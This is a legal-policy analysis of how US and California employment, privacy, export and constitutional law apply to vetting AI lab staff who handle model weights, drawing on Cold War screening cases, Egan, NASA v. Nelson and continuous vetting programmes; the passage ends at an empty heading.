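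ICRAA's definition of a reporting agency also excludes government bodies whose records are mainly for law enforcement, licensing or traffic safety. That exclusion should cover the FBI's files. It applies less clearly to the Pentagon's background investigation files, but a state generally cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's permission. A government recommendation would therefore probably not trigger ICRAA's copy rule.

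| Who does the check? | Does the applicant get advance notice? | Can she see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | Yes, and she must consent in writing | Yes, under ICRAA; also before an adverse decision under federal law |
| Lab's own staff | Yes, but only a general notice under the Consumer Privacy Act | Public records under ICRAA; possibly the rest through a privacy request |
| Federal agency | The lab's general privacy notice; the agency's duties depend on the scheme | Possibly, if the lab holds it; the federal Act's application is unsettled |

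ICRAA also drops the notice, consent and copy rules when an employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. This exception helps with an employee whose badge records look false, but not with an applicant about whom the lab knows nothing. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) points out that some duties remain after the investigation. If the lab dismisses someone because of a firm's report, it must name the firm, and the person could then ask to inspect the file.

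Lyons's claim is therefore right about a hired firm secretly screening applicants, but too broad otherwise. Lyons does not mention the Consumer Privacy Act, which may be the bigger obstacle to secrecy for a lab with its own investigators.

### How much state law should Congress override?

Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA so that technology companies can run their own foreign-influence checks. He does not limit this to particular jobs, so a company could check sales assistants as well as the staff who guard model weights. He also does not say which protections should replace those in the state law.

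In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose a smaller change, in which Congress would override only the relevant procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar laws, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. This is the better starting point, because the case for secrecy depends on what a person in the role could steal. "Similar laws" might also include the Consumer Privacy Act, which Lyons's request does not clearly cover.

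Neither proposal deals with the federal copy rule. Even without ICRAA, a lab that rejected someone because of a hired firm's report would still have to give her a copy first. To remove that requirement, Congress would also have to amend the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

That Act's national security exception offers a model. A federal agency that delays disclosure must put its reasons in writing and, once the investigation is over, give the person the report with any classified parts removed. Congress could create a similar exception for a short list of AI jobs. Investigators could work without alerting a spy, and an innocent applicant would eventually learn what someone had said about her, but possibly long after the job had gone to somebody else.

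Congress could also leave these laws unchanged and have the government hold the sensitive information, which Khawam and Schnabel suggest as the first remedy. That requires less legislation, but the lab would have to defend decisions it could not fully explain, which is risky under discrimination law.

### Birthplace and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. National origin includes the country where a person or her ancestors were born. A lab may not reject an engineer because she was born in China, or investigate her more deeply for that reason alone. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that even a job transfer can violate Title VII if it leaves the employee somewhat worse off, so removing an engineer's access to model weights could also be a violation.

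Asking every applicant the same questions about foreign ties is safer but still carries some risk. If a lab rejects far more people of one national origin because of their answers, it may have to show that the questions are related to the job and necessary for the business. The Trump administration told federal agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them. A lab could defend a question about payments from foreign governments fairly easily, but it would struggle to defend a rule against hiring people whose parents live abroad.

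Under Title VII's national security exception, an employer may refuse someone a job if the position is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order and the person has not met it. A classified contract can create such a requirement, but a lab's own policy or a memorandum offering help to willing companies cannot. If Congress required vetting for people with access to model weights, the exception would probably apply to anyone who failed.

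Title VII does not directly forbid discrimination by citizenship, but a section of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, does. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents in hiring and firing. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The section does not cover people on temporary work visas, though Title VII still protects them from discrimination by national origin.

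The immigration law's exception covers citizenship requirements that come from a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. A job that requires an ordinary security clearance can therefore be limited to citizens. A lab would almost certainly break the law if it advertised a commercial job guarding model weights as "US citizens only" because its security team felt more comfortable that way.

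### Export rules pull the other way

Export law sometimes requires employers to act on a worker's nationality, even though discrimination law requires them to ignore it. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A lab may therefore need a licence to show a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, but might not need one for a British engineer on the same type of visa.

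Most of an AI lab's work is not controlled in this way, and model weights no longer have their own export category. But Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's output can be controlled even when the model is not. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon, a good answer might be controlled technology. The lab cannot restrict access to that answer in advance, because the model does not produce it until someone asks.

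Chinese nationals face the strictest rules. Commerce lets nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a licence, but has no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The State Department, which regulates military technology separately, has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. These rules affect a large group. According to figures that Khawam and Schnabel cite, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

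The Commerce and State Departments determine nationality differently. Commerce looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person has held. An engineer born in China who became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian for a Commerce licence, but the State Department would also treat her as Chinese.

#### How a technology control plan reconciles them

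A technology control plan lets a company hire people without giving all of them the same access. Commerce's guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The company first identifies what export law controls, then finds out which employees are foreign persons. Those employees can do other work while they wait for a licence.

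Khawam and Schnabel would also have AI labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. They would bar some Chinese nationals from tests designed to elicit weapons information, but not from access to models in general. This satisfies export law by restricting particular work instead of banning hiring.

The personnel screening questions about foreign contacts come from a State Department rule under which nationality alone does not bar access. The rule was designed for foreign companies that receive American military technology, so a California lab could copy its questions but could not rely on it as a legal exemption.

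The plan protects the lab only if its restrictions match what export law requires. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under that law, so a lab cannot use the export rules to justify excluding them. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Among other things, the company had required permanent residents to produce foreign passports. A lab should ask about export status separately from the paperwork that proves a new employee may work in the United States.

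### A permanent resident born in China applies

Suppose an engineer born in Shanghai received her green card in 2024. She applies to a San Francisco lab for a commercial job with access to model weights. The job involves no classified information, and no law requires the lab to vet her.

A lab may not advertise a job for citizens only. To comply with export law, it can ask every applicant whether they are a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum, without asking which. An applicant who answers yes isn't a foreign person, so the lab needs no deemed-export licence for them. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which restricted foreign persons, would not have covered that applicant either.

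After interviewing a candidate, the lab makes her an offer conditional on vetting. It may ask about convictions only after making this offer. It gives her the same questionnaire as every other candidate for the role, with a privacy notice explaining how it will use the answers. The questionnaire covers foreign income, official positions and pressure from foreign governments. She reports that her parents live in Shanghai and that she calls them every week. The lab can ask whether anyone has tried to pressure her through them, as long as it asks other candidates with family abroad the same question.

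The lab then hires a screening firm, gives her separate federal and California disclosures, and gets her written permission. She ticks the box to receive a copy of the report. The firm finds that she left a consulting contract with a Chinese university, which ended in 2021, off the questionnaire. If the contract had ended in 2018, the firm would probably have had to leave it out of the report.

Before the lab withdraws the offer because of the contract, it must show her the report, and it would be wise to ask her for an explanation. She might have an old email in which her employer approved the work, or she might be unable to say what the university paid her for. The lab could lawfully reject her for not disclosing the contract, provided it would treat an engineer from Ohio with an undisclosed French contract the same way.

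The lab also asks a federal agency to help vet her, with her consent. The agency replies that she should not work on the weights unsupervised but gives no reason, so the lab cannot tell whether her birthplace played a part. If the lab rejects her and she sues under Title VII, the national security exception will probably not help the lab, because the vetting was voluntary. The lab could say that it relied on the agency in good faith, but it would have trouble proving that the agency's reason was lawful.

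If the lab already follows the SL5 standard's two-person rule, it can take the advice and still hire her on the same terms as her colleagues. If the agency had advised against any access, the lab would have to choose between the security risk and the legal risk. It could ask the agency for a reason the lab was allowed to use, or for confirmation that the advice did not depend on her origin.

Once the employee starts work, the lab can monitor her account under the same rules it applies to other staff. It cannot give her a lie-detector test just because she has visited her parents. If its logs later showed that she had copied part of a model to a private server, the lab could suspend her access at once, hire investigators without telling her and, after explaining its suspicions in writing, ask her to take the test. California law would still forbid the lab to require the test as a condition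 of keeping her job.

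## What could a lab employee do about a wrong decision?

A lab employee who loses access to model weights because an agency advised against her has no procedure for getting written reasons or a hearing, and no court appears to have ruled on a case like hers. A defence contractor's engineer can usually get written reasons and a hearing when the government refuses her a security clearance, though courts will rarely decide whether the refusal was right. The nearest precedents for the lab employee's case date from the Cold War, when the government screened merchant seamen and dock workers. Like most lab staff, they worked for private employers in jobs that did not depend on classified information.

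### Screening the waterfront

In 1950, during the Korean War, Congress passed the Magnuson Act, which let the president protect ships and ports against sabotage. President Truman then barred anyone from working on an American merchant ship unless the Commandant of the Coast Guard was satisfied with their "character and habits of life". The Commandant could refuse suspected saboteurs, people under foreign influence, and members of any organisation that the Attorney General had listed as subversive.

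By 1956 the Coast Guard had checked hundreds of thousands of seamen and dock workers against government files and refused more than 3,000, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for the February 26 NSC Meeting* (1959). The FBI had listed about 400 of those people for possible detention if war came.

A seaman first learned of any problem from a form letter saying he could no longer work at sea. He could appeal to a local board and then a national one, each made up of a Coast Guard officer, a management representative and a union representative. He could not see the file the board had on him. Even if he persuaded the board, it could only recommend a decision to the Commandant. The chairman of the San Francisco board testified that he did not know who the informers were, or whether they had witnessed what they described.

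### Why the hearings were unfair

Lawrence Parker, a ship's waiter, and five other seamen sued the Coast Guard officers who ran the programme in San Francisco. The trial judge ordered the Coast Guard to give fuller reasons but let it leave out anything that might identify an informer. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled two to one that this was not enough.

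In one example, an acquaintance reports that a seaman spoke disparagingly of the American flag. To protect the informer's identity, officials would have to hide the accusation itself, because the seaman would know who had heard him. He would never get to explain that the informer was his bitter rival for a union post.

The judges accepted that the government could screen seamen. But they held that due process under the Fifth Amendment required it to tell a man what he had supposedly done and hear his answer before making a final decision. They thought his freedom to follow his occupation deserved more protection than a government employee's claim to a job, and noted that lawful foreign residents also have a right to due process. The judges warned that if officials could deny seamen these protections, they could also deny them to "multitudes of others", including railway staff and munitions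 workers. That group would easily include an engineer who guards model weights.

The Ninth Circuit left open whether a better-designed programme could limit the right to question informers, so *Parker* is a much stronger precedent for notice and a hearing than for a right to confront every source. *Parker* also predates the test that courts have generally used since 1976 to decide how much procedure a person is owed. They weigh her interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government, so a judge today would not simply copy the earlier ruling.

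### Questions the law did not authorise

The screening continued in a weaker form. In 1964 a ship's engineer named Schneider, who had spent 15 years in other trades, applied to go back to sea. In a questionnaire, the Coast Guard asked whether he had ever been associated with any of more than 250 listed organisations. It also asked about his attitude towards communism and the American form of government. Schneider admitted that he had once belonged to the Communist Party and said he had left because he disagreed with its methods. He refused to answer anything more, and the Coast Guard stopped processing his application.

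Schneider won his case in the Supreme Court, *Schneider v. Smith* (1968). The justices found that the Magnuson Act gave the president no express power to screen the crews of American ships. The Act covered "sabotage or other subversive acts", and they refused to read those words as covering a man's beliefs or reading habits, because doing so would raise serious First Amendment problems. Two months later, in *McBride v. Smith* (1968), they set aside a lower court's ruling in another case against the Coast Guard Commandant.

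Justice Abe Fortas added that Congress could authorise "an appropriate personnel screening program". Congress did so for ports in 2002, and workers who are refused today's port card can get reasons and appeal. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still contained the old test, requiring the Commandant to consider a port worker's "character and habits of life".

The June memorandum's phrase "assisting with personnel vetting" is at least as vague as the wording in *Schneider*. An agency that only advises a willing lab has a stronger legal position than the Coast Guard had, because the memorandum does not bar anyone from working. But an agency that wanted to ask researchers about their politics or their opinions on military AI would probably need much clearer authority from Congress, and even then it might lose under the First Amendment.

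### An engineer and his ex-wife's friends

William Greene ran a company that built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. He had held security clearances three times. In 1951 a Pentagon board revoked them because he had associated with alleged Communists and visited the Russian embassy. Greene explained that the alleged Communists were his former wife's friends and that he had gone to the embassy to sell the company's products. A review board believed him and restored his access to secret work.

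In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode that decision without a hearing and asked the company to exclude him. The company dismissed him, and his salary fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as a draftsman in an architect's office. When he got another hearing a year later, officials relied on reports from informers he could not question. They asked his witnesses whether his ex-wife slept on a board and whether she wore shoes to receive guests. He was also accused of attending an alleged Communist front's dinner, which several Supreme Court justices had attended too.

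In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene on the narrow ground that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Pentagon to take away people's careers without letting them confront and question their accusers. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a programme if it were explicitly authorised. In 1964, more than ten years after Greene lost his job, the Court ruled that the government owed him compensation for lost earnings.

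President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10865* (Office of the Federal Register, 1960) gave people in industry a formal way to dispute decisions about their access to classified information. Before a final refusal, an applicant normally gets a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security permits. She can reply under oath, appear in person with a lawyer and question people who have made statements against her. The final notice must give the result on each allegation. Any refusal is a judgement about the national interest and "in no sense" a finding that she is disloyal.

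The order would help a lab's cleared staff, but it does not apply to unclassified work. Its history still shows that the government can run a large vetting programme and give people hearings.

### Why courts rarely second-guess a refusal

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

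The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether a dismissed Navy employee's job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed the proper steps and whether it could have moved him to another post. The Board could not decide whether he deserved the clearance. The Court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that granting one means predicting what someone may do, sometimes because of things outside their control, such as close relatives in a hostile country. It thought outsiders were badly placed to judge such predictions.

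Congress could let judges review vetting decisions about AI staff, because the majority in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* said that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), a report for the Law Library of Congress, Louis Fisher pointed out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, although officials often cite it for broad presidential power. Justice White, joined by two colleagues, argued in dissent that existing law already protected secrets without denying Egan a hearing on the reasons for his dismissal.

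Courts can also hear some claims despite *Egan*. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear a discrimination claim from an engineer of Iranian descent whose employer had dismissed him for lacking a clearance. The judges could examine the company's motives without reviewing the government's clearance decision, but the engineer lost for lack of evidence.

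### Would *Egan* cover unclassified work?

The government's best precedent is the Federal Circuit's *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013). Rhonda Conyers was an accounting technician for the Pentagon, and Devon Northover helped manage a shop for military families. Neither needed classified information, but the Pentagon had labelled their jobs "sensitive" and found both employees ineligible to hold them. Seven of the ten judges ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review such decisions either. The Board (2013) had objected that an earlier ruling in the case extended *Egan* to unclassified "national security information" without defining the term.

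The Federal Circuit limited its decision to the Defense Department's own employees. *Egan*'s reasoning also concerns the president's control over the government's secrets and who holds "a position in the Executive Branch". A lab engineer holds no such position, and the weights belong to her employer. In 1959 Attorney General William Rogers made a similar distinction about port workers, who worked for neither the government nor its contractors. He preferred that the courts consider the right to confront witnesses in the government's "more critical" programmes.

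One can therefore infer, fairly confidently, that *Egan* would not automatically stop a court from reviewing a decision about unclassified lab work. Judges might still defer heavily to an agency's prediction that someone could become a spy. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September 2026 a divided appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national security grounds for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain. That case was about buying software, not vetting people, but it suggests judges will not necessarily be more sceptical just because the subject is AI.

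Courts have been more willing to require a procedure. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* describes a July 2026 ruling for intelligence officers dismissed over their involvement in diversity and accessibility work. The government asked the full court to review the ruling the next month, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

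### When does a lab's decision become the government's?

Because the Constitution restricts the government and not private companies, it doesn't entitle an engineer to a hearing when a lab cuts off her access on its own initiative. The lab owes her only what employment and privacy law require.

Greene's employer, not the Navy, dismissed him. But the company's contract required it to exclude anyone the Navy named, so the Supreme Court wrote that it "had no choice but to comply". The Court therefore treated his injury as the government's doing and let him sue. A lab that receives voluntary advice can, at least on paper, choose not to follow it.

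Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it forced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Approval alone is not enough. An agency that wrote "we have concerns about this person" would probably not be responsible for the lab's decision. It probably would be if it added a warning about the lab's contracts, but the engineer would have to prove that the warning existed.

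The government can also become responsible without issuing an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed, but did not require, railways to give certain drug tests. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, partly because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and the government wanted to share the results. If Congress overrode California's background-report law so that labs could check for foreign influence, and the labs passed their findings to the FBI, the arrangement would look quite similar. *Skinner* was about searches, so its reasoning is less certain to apply to a dismissal.

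The engineer would also have to show that she had lost something the Constitution protects. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the Navy to exclude a cook from a weapons factory without a hearing, partly because she could still cook elsewhere. Taking an engineer off one project is closer to that case. If an unfavourable vetting result followed her to every frontier lab, her position would be much like Greene's.

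| What happened? | Whom could she challenge? | What might she get? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency refuses a clearance for classified work | The agency | Reasons and a hearing; little court review of the merits | Settled |
| A new law bars her from the weights without agency approval | The agency | Notice, a hearing and perhaps a review of the merits | *Parker* supports the hearing; the review is an inference |
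| An agency pressures the lab to remove her | The agency, perhaps the lab | The same, if she can prove the pressure | Inference from *Greene* and *Blum* |
| The lab follows advice it could have ignored | Mainly the lab | Remedies under employment or privacy law | Likely, but untested |

### Would she ever find out?

The seamen at least knew that the Coast Guard had barred them. If a lab followed an agency's advice by never choosing an engineer for the team that handles the model weights, she might assume that her manager preferred someone else. The June memorandum does not require anyone to tell her the real reason.

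A lab employee would first have to suspect that the government was involved. She could then ask the lab for her personal information under California's privacy law. If she were a citizen or permanent resident, she could also request her file from the agency under the federal Privacy Act of 1974. But agencies can withhold classified material and protect confidential sources, so she might get a heavily censored page or nothing useful. She could also sue the lab for discrimination and demand its documents, but the government could then ask the judge to keep state secrets out of the case.

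### What would a fair procedure require?

*Parker* suggests that someone should tell a lab employee when an agency has advised against her, even if the lab made the final decision. She also needs an accusation specific enough to answer. If it is "payments from this company in 2023" rather than "foreign ties," she can respond with a bank statement or a contract.

The employee should then be able to reply, with a lawyer's help, to an official who did not investigate her and has the power to change the advice. The Coast Guard's boards lacked that power. The official should answer each allegation in writing, as Eisenhower's order requires, and ask only about conduct and real sources of pressure on her, which would be consistent with *Schneider*. If the agency was wrong, it should correct the record with every lab that received its advice. Greene sought a similar correction when he asked the courts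 to make the government tell his former employer that the revocation was void.

Deadlines also matter. Greene waited almost three years for the final decision on his second case. An AI researcher who waited that long would probably miss several generations of models, so the lab should keep paying her and give her other work while she appeals.

The main objection is that these rights could expose sources. The FBI told the trial court in Parker's case that almost none of its sources would keep talking without secrecy. Later events give that warning some support. By June 1958 the Coast Guard had given papers to more than 300 people it had refused as security risks, and it was considering how to revoke those papers through fairer hearings. The State Department note records only two successful revocations. In another 65 cases officials were still checking whether witnesses could testify. But in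 99 cases they judged the evidence and witnesses insufficient, which suggests that secrecy had also protected some weak accusations.

Disclosing the evidence could carry higher stakes at an AI lab. Much of the evidence against waterfront workers was talk from acquaintances, while the evidence against a researcher might be an intercepted message from a foreign intelligence service. Revealing the message could end the interception, and even if the researcher saw it, she could not cross-examine it.

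Eisenhower's order contains the usual compromise, which lets officials use an intelligence informant's statement without letting the applicant question the informant. The head of the agency that supplied the statement must first certify that naming the informant would substantially harm the national interest. Officials must give the applicant as full a summary as security permits and take into account that she could not test the evidence. Only the head of the department may then refuse her, after personally reviewing the case. Similar rules cover classified documents. In some security cases, Britain and Canada go further by appointing a lawyer who can see the secret evidence and argue for the person, but who generally may not discuss that evidence with them.

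Section 9 of the order also lets a department head skip the whole procedure when following it would be inconsistent with national security. A scheme for AI labs would probably need a similar exception for active spy investigations. Requiring the agency to publish each year how often it used the exception would make routine use harder.

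## What are the objections to continuous government monitoring?

The main objections to continuous monitoring are about what it does to people who have done nothing wrong. Most people under continuous vetting never receive a bad result, so notice and a hearing don't help them, but the government still searches their records for as long as they keep their access.

### What the government collects

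The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2020) says the automated checks draw on seven kinds of data: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit reports and commercial public records. When a search produces an alert, staff at DCSA, the Pentagon's background investigation agency, first check that it is real and worth pursuing. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains that investigators then gather the facts. The agency may help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

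Social media is not on the list, but Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* reports that William Lietzau, then the agency's director, expected a later stage to include it. Since 2016, federal policy has let clearance investigators read public posts but not demand passwords or send friend requests.

The databases also contain little information about whom a person knows. The government learns about foreign friends and partners mostly from clearance holders themselves, through reports required by Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017. Clearance holders must submit an itinerary before a private trip abroad and normally must wait for approval. They must also report any contact with a foreign intelligence service and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection,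 obligation or intimacy.

People with Secret clearances must also report arrests, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for drug or alcohol problems. People with Top Secret clearances must report all of that plus foreign bank accounts, a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days, marriage, voting in a foreign election, and any unusual windfall of $10,000 or more. The directive also requires clearance holders to report concerns about one another, including unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, mental health problems that might affect someone's ability to protect secrets, and "any activity that raises doubts" about a colleague's eligibility.

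These duties would burden a frontier lab more than a radar contractor. An engineer in San Francisco may share a flat with a colleague from India and sell company shares for far more than $10,000. Even defence contractors have found the paperwork hard. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* counts more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, and the Pentagon acknowledged early on that filing thousands of trip reports one at a time would be difficult.

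An ordinary fingerprint check shows a person's record on a single day. Under its Rap Back service, the FBI keeps the fingerprints and alerts an authorised subscriber if the person has a new encounter with the police, such as an arrest. A notice in the Federal Register (2016) describes this as "near real-time notice of criminal events".

### Could this cover staff who have no clearance?

The government could not simply enrol a lab's commercial staff in continuous vetting, because Congress and the White House set it up for people who are eligible for classified information or hold sensitive positions. Directive 3 has the same limits, but its definition of a sensitive position includes any job "within or in support of an agency" whose holder could materially harm national security, even if the holder works for a contractor and sees nothing classified. An agency could perhaps apply that definition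 to an engineer who maintains an unclassified AI service for the military, but it would be very hard to apply to one who trains the lab's next commercial model.

A lab could copy some of Directive 3's duties into its own policy, within the limits of employment and privacy law, but it could not get the suspicious-transaction reports that banks file with the Treasury or the government's border-crossing records.

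Rap Back is the most likely of these systems to reach lab staff, because it already covers many private workers. AAAE's *Summary of TSA Monthly Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* reports that the TSA reminded airports that everyone with a badge for their secure areas, except some government employees, had to be enrolled by 29 March 2024. But, like a one-time FBI check, Rap Back needs a separate legal basis for each group. California Department of Justice's *New Federal Rap Back Service Available* (2025) tells agencies that the FBI will review the statute they rely on and will reject any that lets a private entity receive the records.

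If California passed such a law for people who handle model weights, a state agency, not the lab, would receive the arrest notices. The agency might never learn how some cases ended, because 26 states do not send outcomes to the FBI.

Even telling the lab the result could be a problem. The FBI's *Noncriminal Justice Access to Criminal History Record Information Policy Reference Guide* (2021) treats anything that confirms whether someone has a record as part of the record. This can include a pass or fail based mainly on the FBI's check, unless the agency has recognised authority or an inherent need to release it. A slower option is for the agency to use the FBI's record as a lead, get the file from the local court, and share that file, as long as neither the request nor the result refers to the FBI check.

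### The scientists who sued NASA

The closest Supreme Court case is *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). The Jet Propulsion Laboratory builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it and employs its staff. After President Bush ordered a common identification standard in 2004 for people who enter federal facilities, NASA changed its contract with Caltech to require background checks. Anyone who had not completed one by October 2007 would lose access to the laboratory and could expect Caltech to dismiss them.

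Robert Nelson, an astronomer, and 27 colleagues sued. They did unclassified work in jobs that the government did not consider sensitive. One question they objected to asked people who had used illegal drugs in the past year about any treatment or counselling. They also objected to a form, sent by the government to former landlords and other references, that asked for adverse information about a person's finances, drinking, mental stability, "general behavior or conduct" and "other matters". The Ninth Circuit blocked both.

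The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Court would "assume, without deciding" that the Constitution gives people some right to keep personal information from the government, but that the questions were lawful because they were reasonable. The government was managing its own operations, which gives it more freedom than when it regulates the public. The Court saw no reason to treat a contractor's staff differently from civil servants who do similar work. NASA did not have to prove that each question was necessary or that a less intrusive one would not work. Open-ended questions were acceptable because nobody can list in advance every reason to distrust someone. Alito also relied on the federal Privacy Act, which limits whom the government may share such information with.

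The Court left open whether a constitutional right to informational privacy exists. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that it does not. The employees also challenged the criteria that NASA might use to judge their answers. One document included sexual conduct among those criteria. The Ninth Circuit considered the challenge to the criteria premature, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

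*Nelson* would help the government defend similar questions for lab staff who work in a federal building or on a federal contract. It is a weaker precedent for a lab's commercial work, where the government owns neither the premises nor the model. The case also involved only a single check, and an engineer could argue that years of automated searches reveal much more. The Court reasoned similarly in 2018 when it required police to get a warrant for a week or more of someone's phone location records. The engineer's written consent would weaken her argument, though less so if she would have lost the job by refusing.

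### A Communist in a shipyard

Eugene Robel was a machinist at a private shipyard in Seattle and a member of the Communist Party. In 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the yard a "defense facility", which made it a crime under a 1950 law for Robel to keep working there. Prosecutors charged him the next year. He went back to work at the shipyard while the case went through the courts, which suggests that nobody thought him an urgent danger.

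In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by six votes to two because it violated the First Amendment right of association. Chief Justice Earl Warren objected that the ban covered passive members as well as active ones, members who rejected the party's unlawful aims, and people whose jobs were not sensitive. He accepted that Congress could pass a narrow law to keep would-be saboteurs out of sensitive jobs in defence plants.

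Congress could probably follow that advice by passing a law to vet people who can copy or alter a model that the military depends on. A law that barred every member of a Chinese alumni association, or of a group that campaigns to halt AI development, would have the same fault as the ban on Robel. The decision restricts only the government, so it would not stop a lab from adopting such a rule on its own.

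### Would researchers stop speaking up?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing safety concerns, and they asked for an anonymous way to reach regulators and independent experts. Government monitoring would give critics reason to worry about offending the government as well as their employers, especially critics of military AI whose background investigators work for the Pentagon.

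Directive 3 requires clearance holders to report an approach from the media if the journalist wants classified or legally protected information, even if they reveal nothing. "Media" includes anyone who publishes information about national security online, so a safety researcher with a newsletter could count. A lab that copied this rule and replaced "classified" with "confidential" would require its staff to report almost any serious conversation with a journalist about the lab's safety record.

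Arrest notices could also discourage protest. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), pointed out in The Intercept's *The FBI Is Building a National Watchlist That Gives Companies Real-Time Updates* (2017) that people might lose their jobs after being arrested at demonstrations or for filming officials. She said it was unclear whether the employer would know that the arrest arose from protected activity.

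Supporters of monitoring have a fairly good answer to the concern about whistleblowing. None of the seven categories of data records what someone tells a regulator, and copying model weights is not whistleblowing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But because the law binds developers, it does not clearly cover a federal agency's advice to a lab. It also does not protect staff who speak to a newspaper.

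A researcher worried about monitoring would have trouble getting help from a court before it harmed her. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge from people who said the mere existence of an Army surveillance programme discouraged them from speaking. Protection would therefore have to come from the design of the scheme. Exempting media contacts from the reporting duties and ignoring protest arrests that do not lead to a conviction would remove much of the deterrent to speech and protest, with little loss of security.

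### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese posts or funding. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, identified 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of all defendants. Many of the rest were abroad or awaiting trial, so courts had not yet decided whether they were guilty.

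Some of the China Initiative's prosecutions failed badly. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the Chinese ties in question. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor, after the jury deadlocked. In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the initiative. He said he had found no decisions based on bias, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

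The effect on scientists seems to have been considerable. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The most worried scientists may have been the most likely to respond, but a frontier lab would have reason to care even if the true figures were half as high.

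Continuous vetting could make this worse because false alarms add up over time. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent employees each year, but 5 percent of those with close family in China, because they travel there more often. These rates are assumptions. If each year's chance is independent, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − yearly false-alarm rate)^years

Over five years, the chance is about 5 percent for most employees and 23 percent for those with family in China. The most suspicious thing the second group would have done is visit their parents.

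The reply is that Chinese intelligence does recruit this way. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, helped arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk in Nanjing, and then asked for technical information. The company and the engineer cooperated with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

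That case is good evidence that the threat is real, but weaker evidence for watching everyone with relatives in China, since the FBI succeeded by pursuing one recruiter with the help of the man he had approached. An engineer who fears that reporting an approach will count against her is less likely to help. A fairer system would raise an alert for conduct, such as an undisclosed payment, but not for a trip alone. The agency could also publish how often its alerts about different groups are wrong.

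### Where else the data could go

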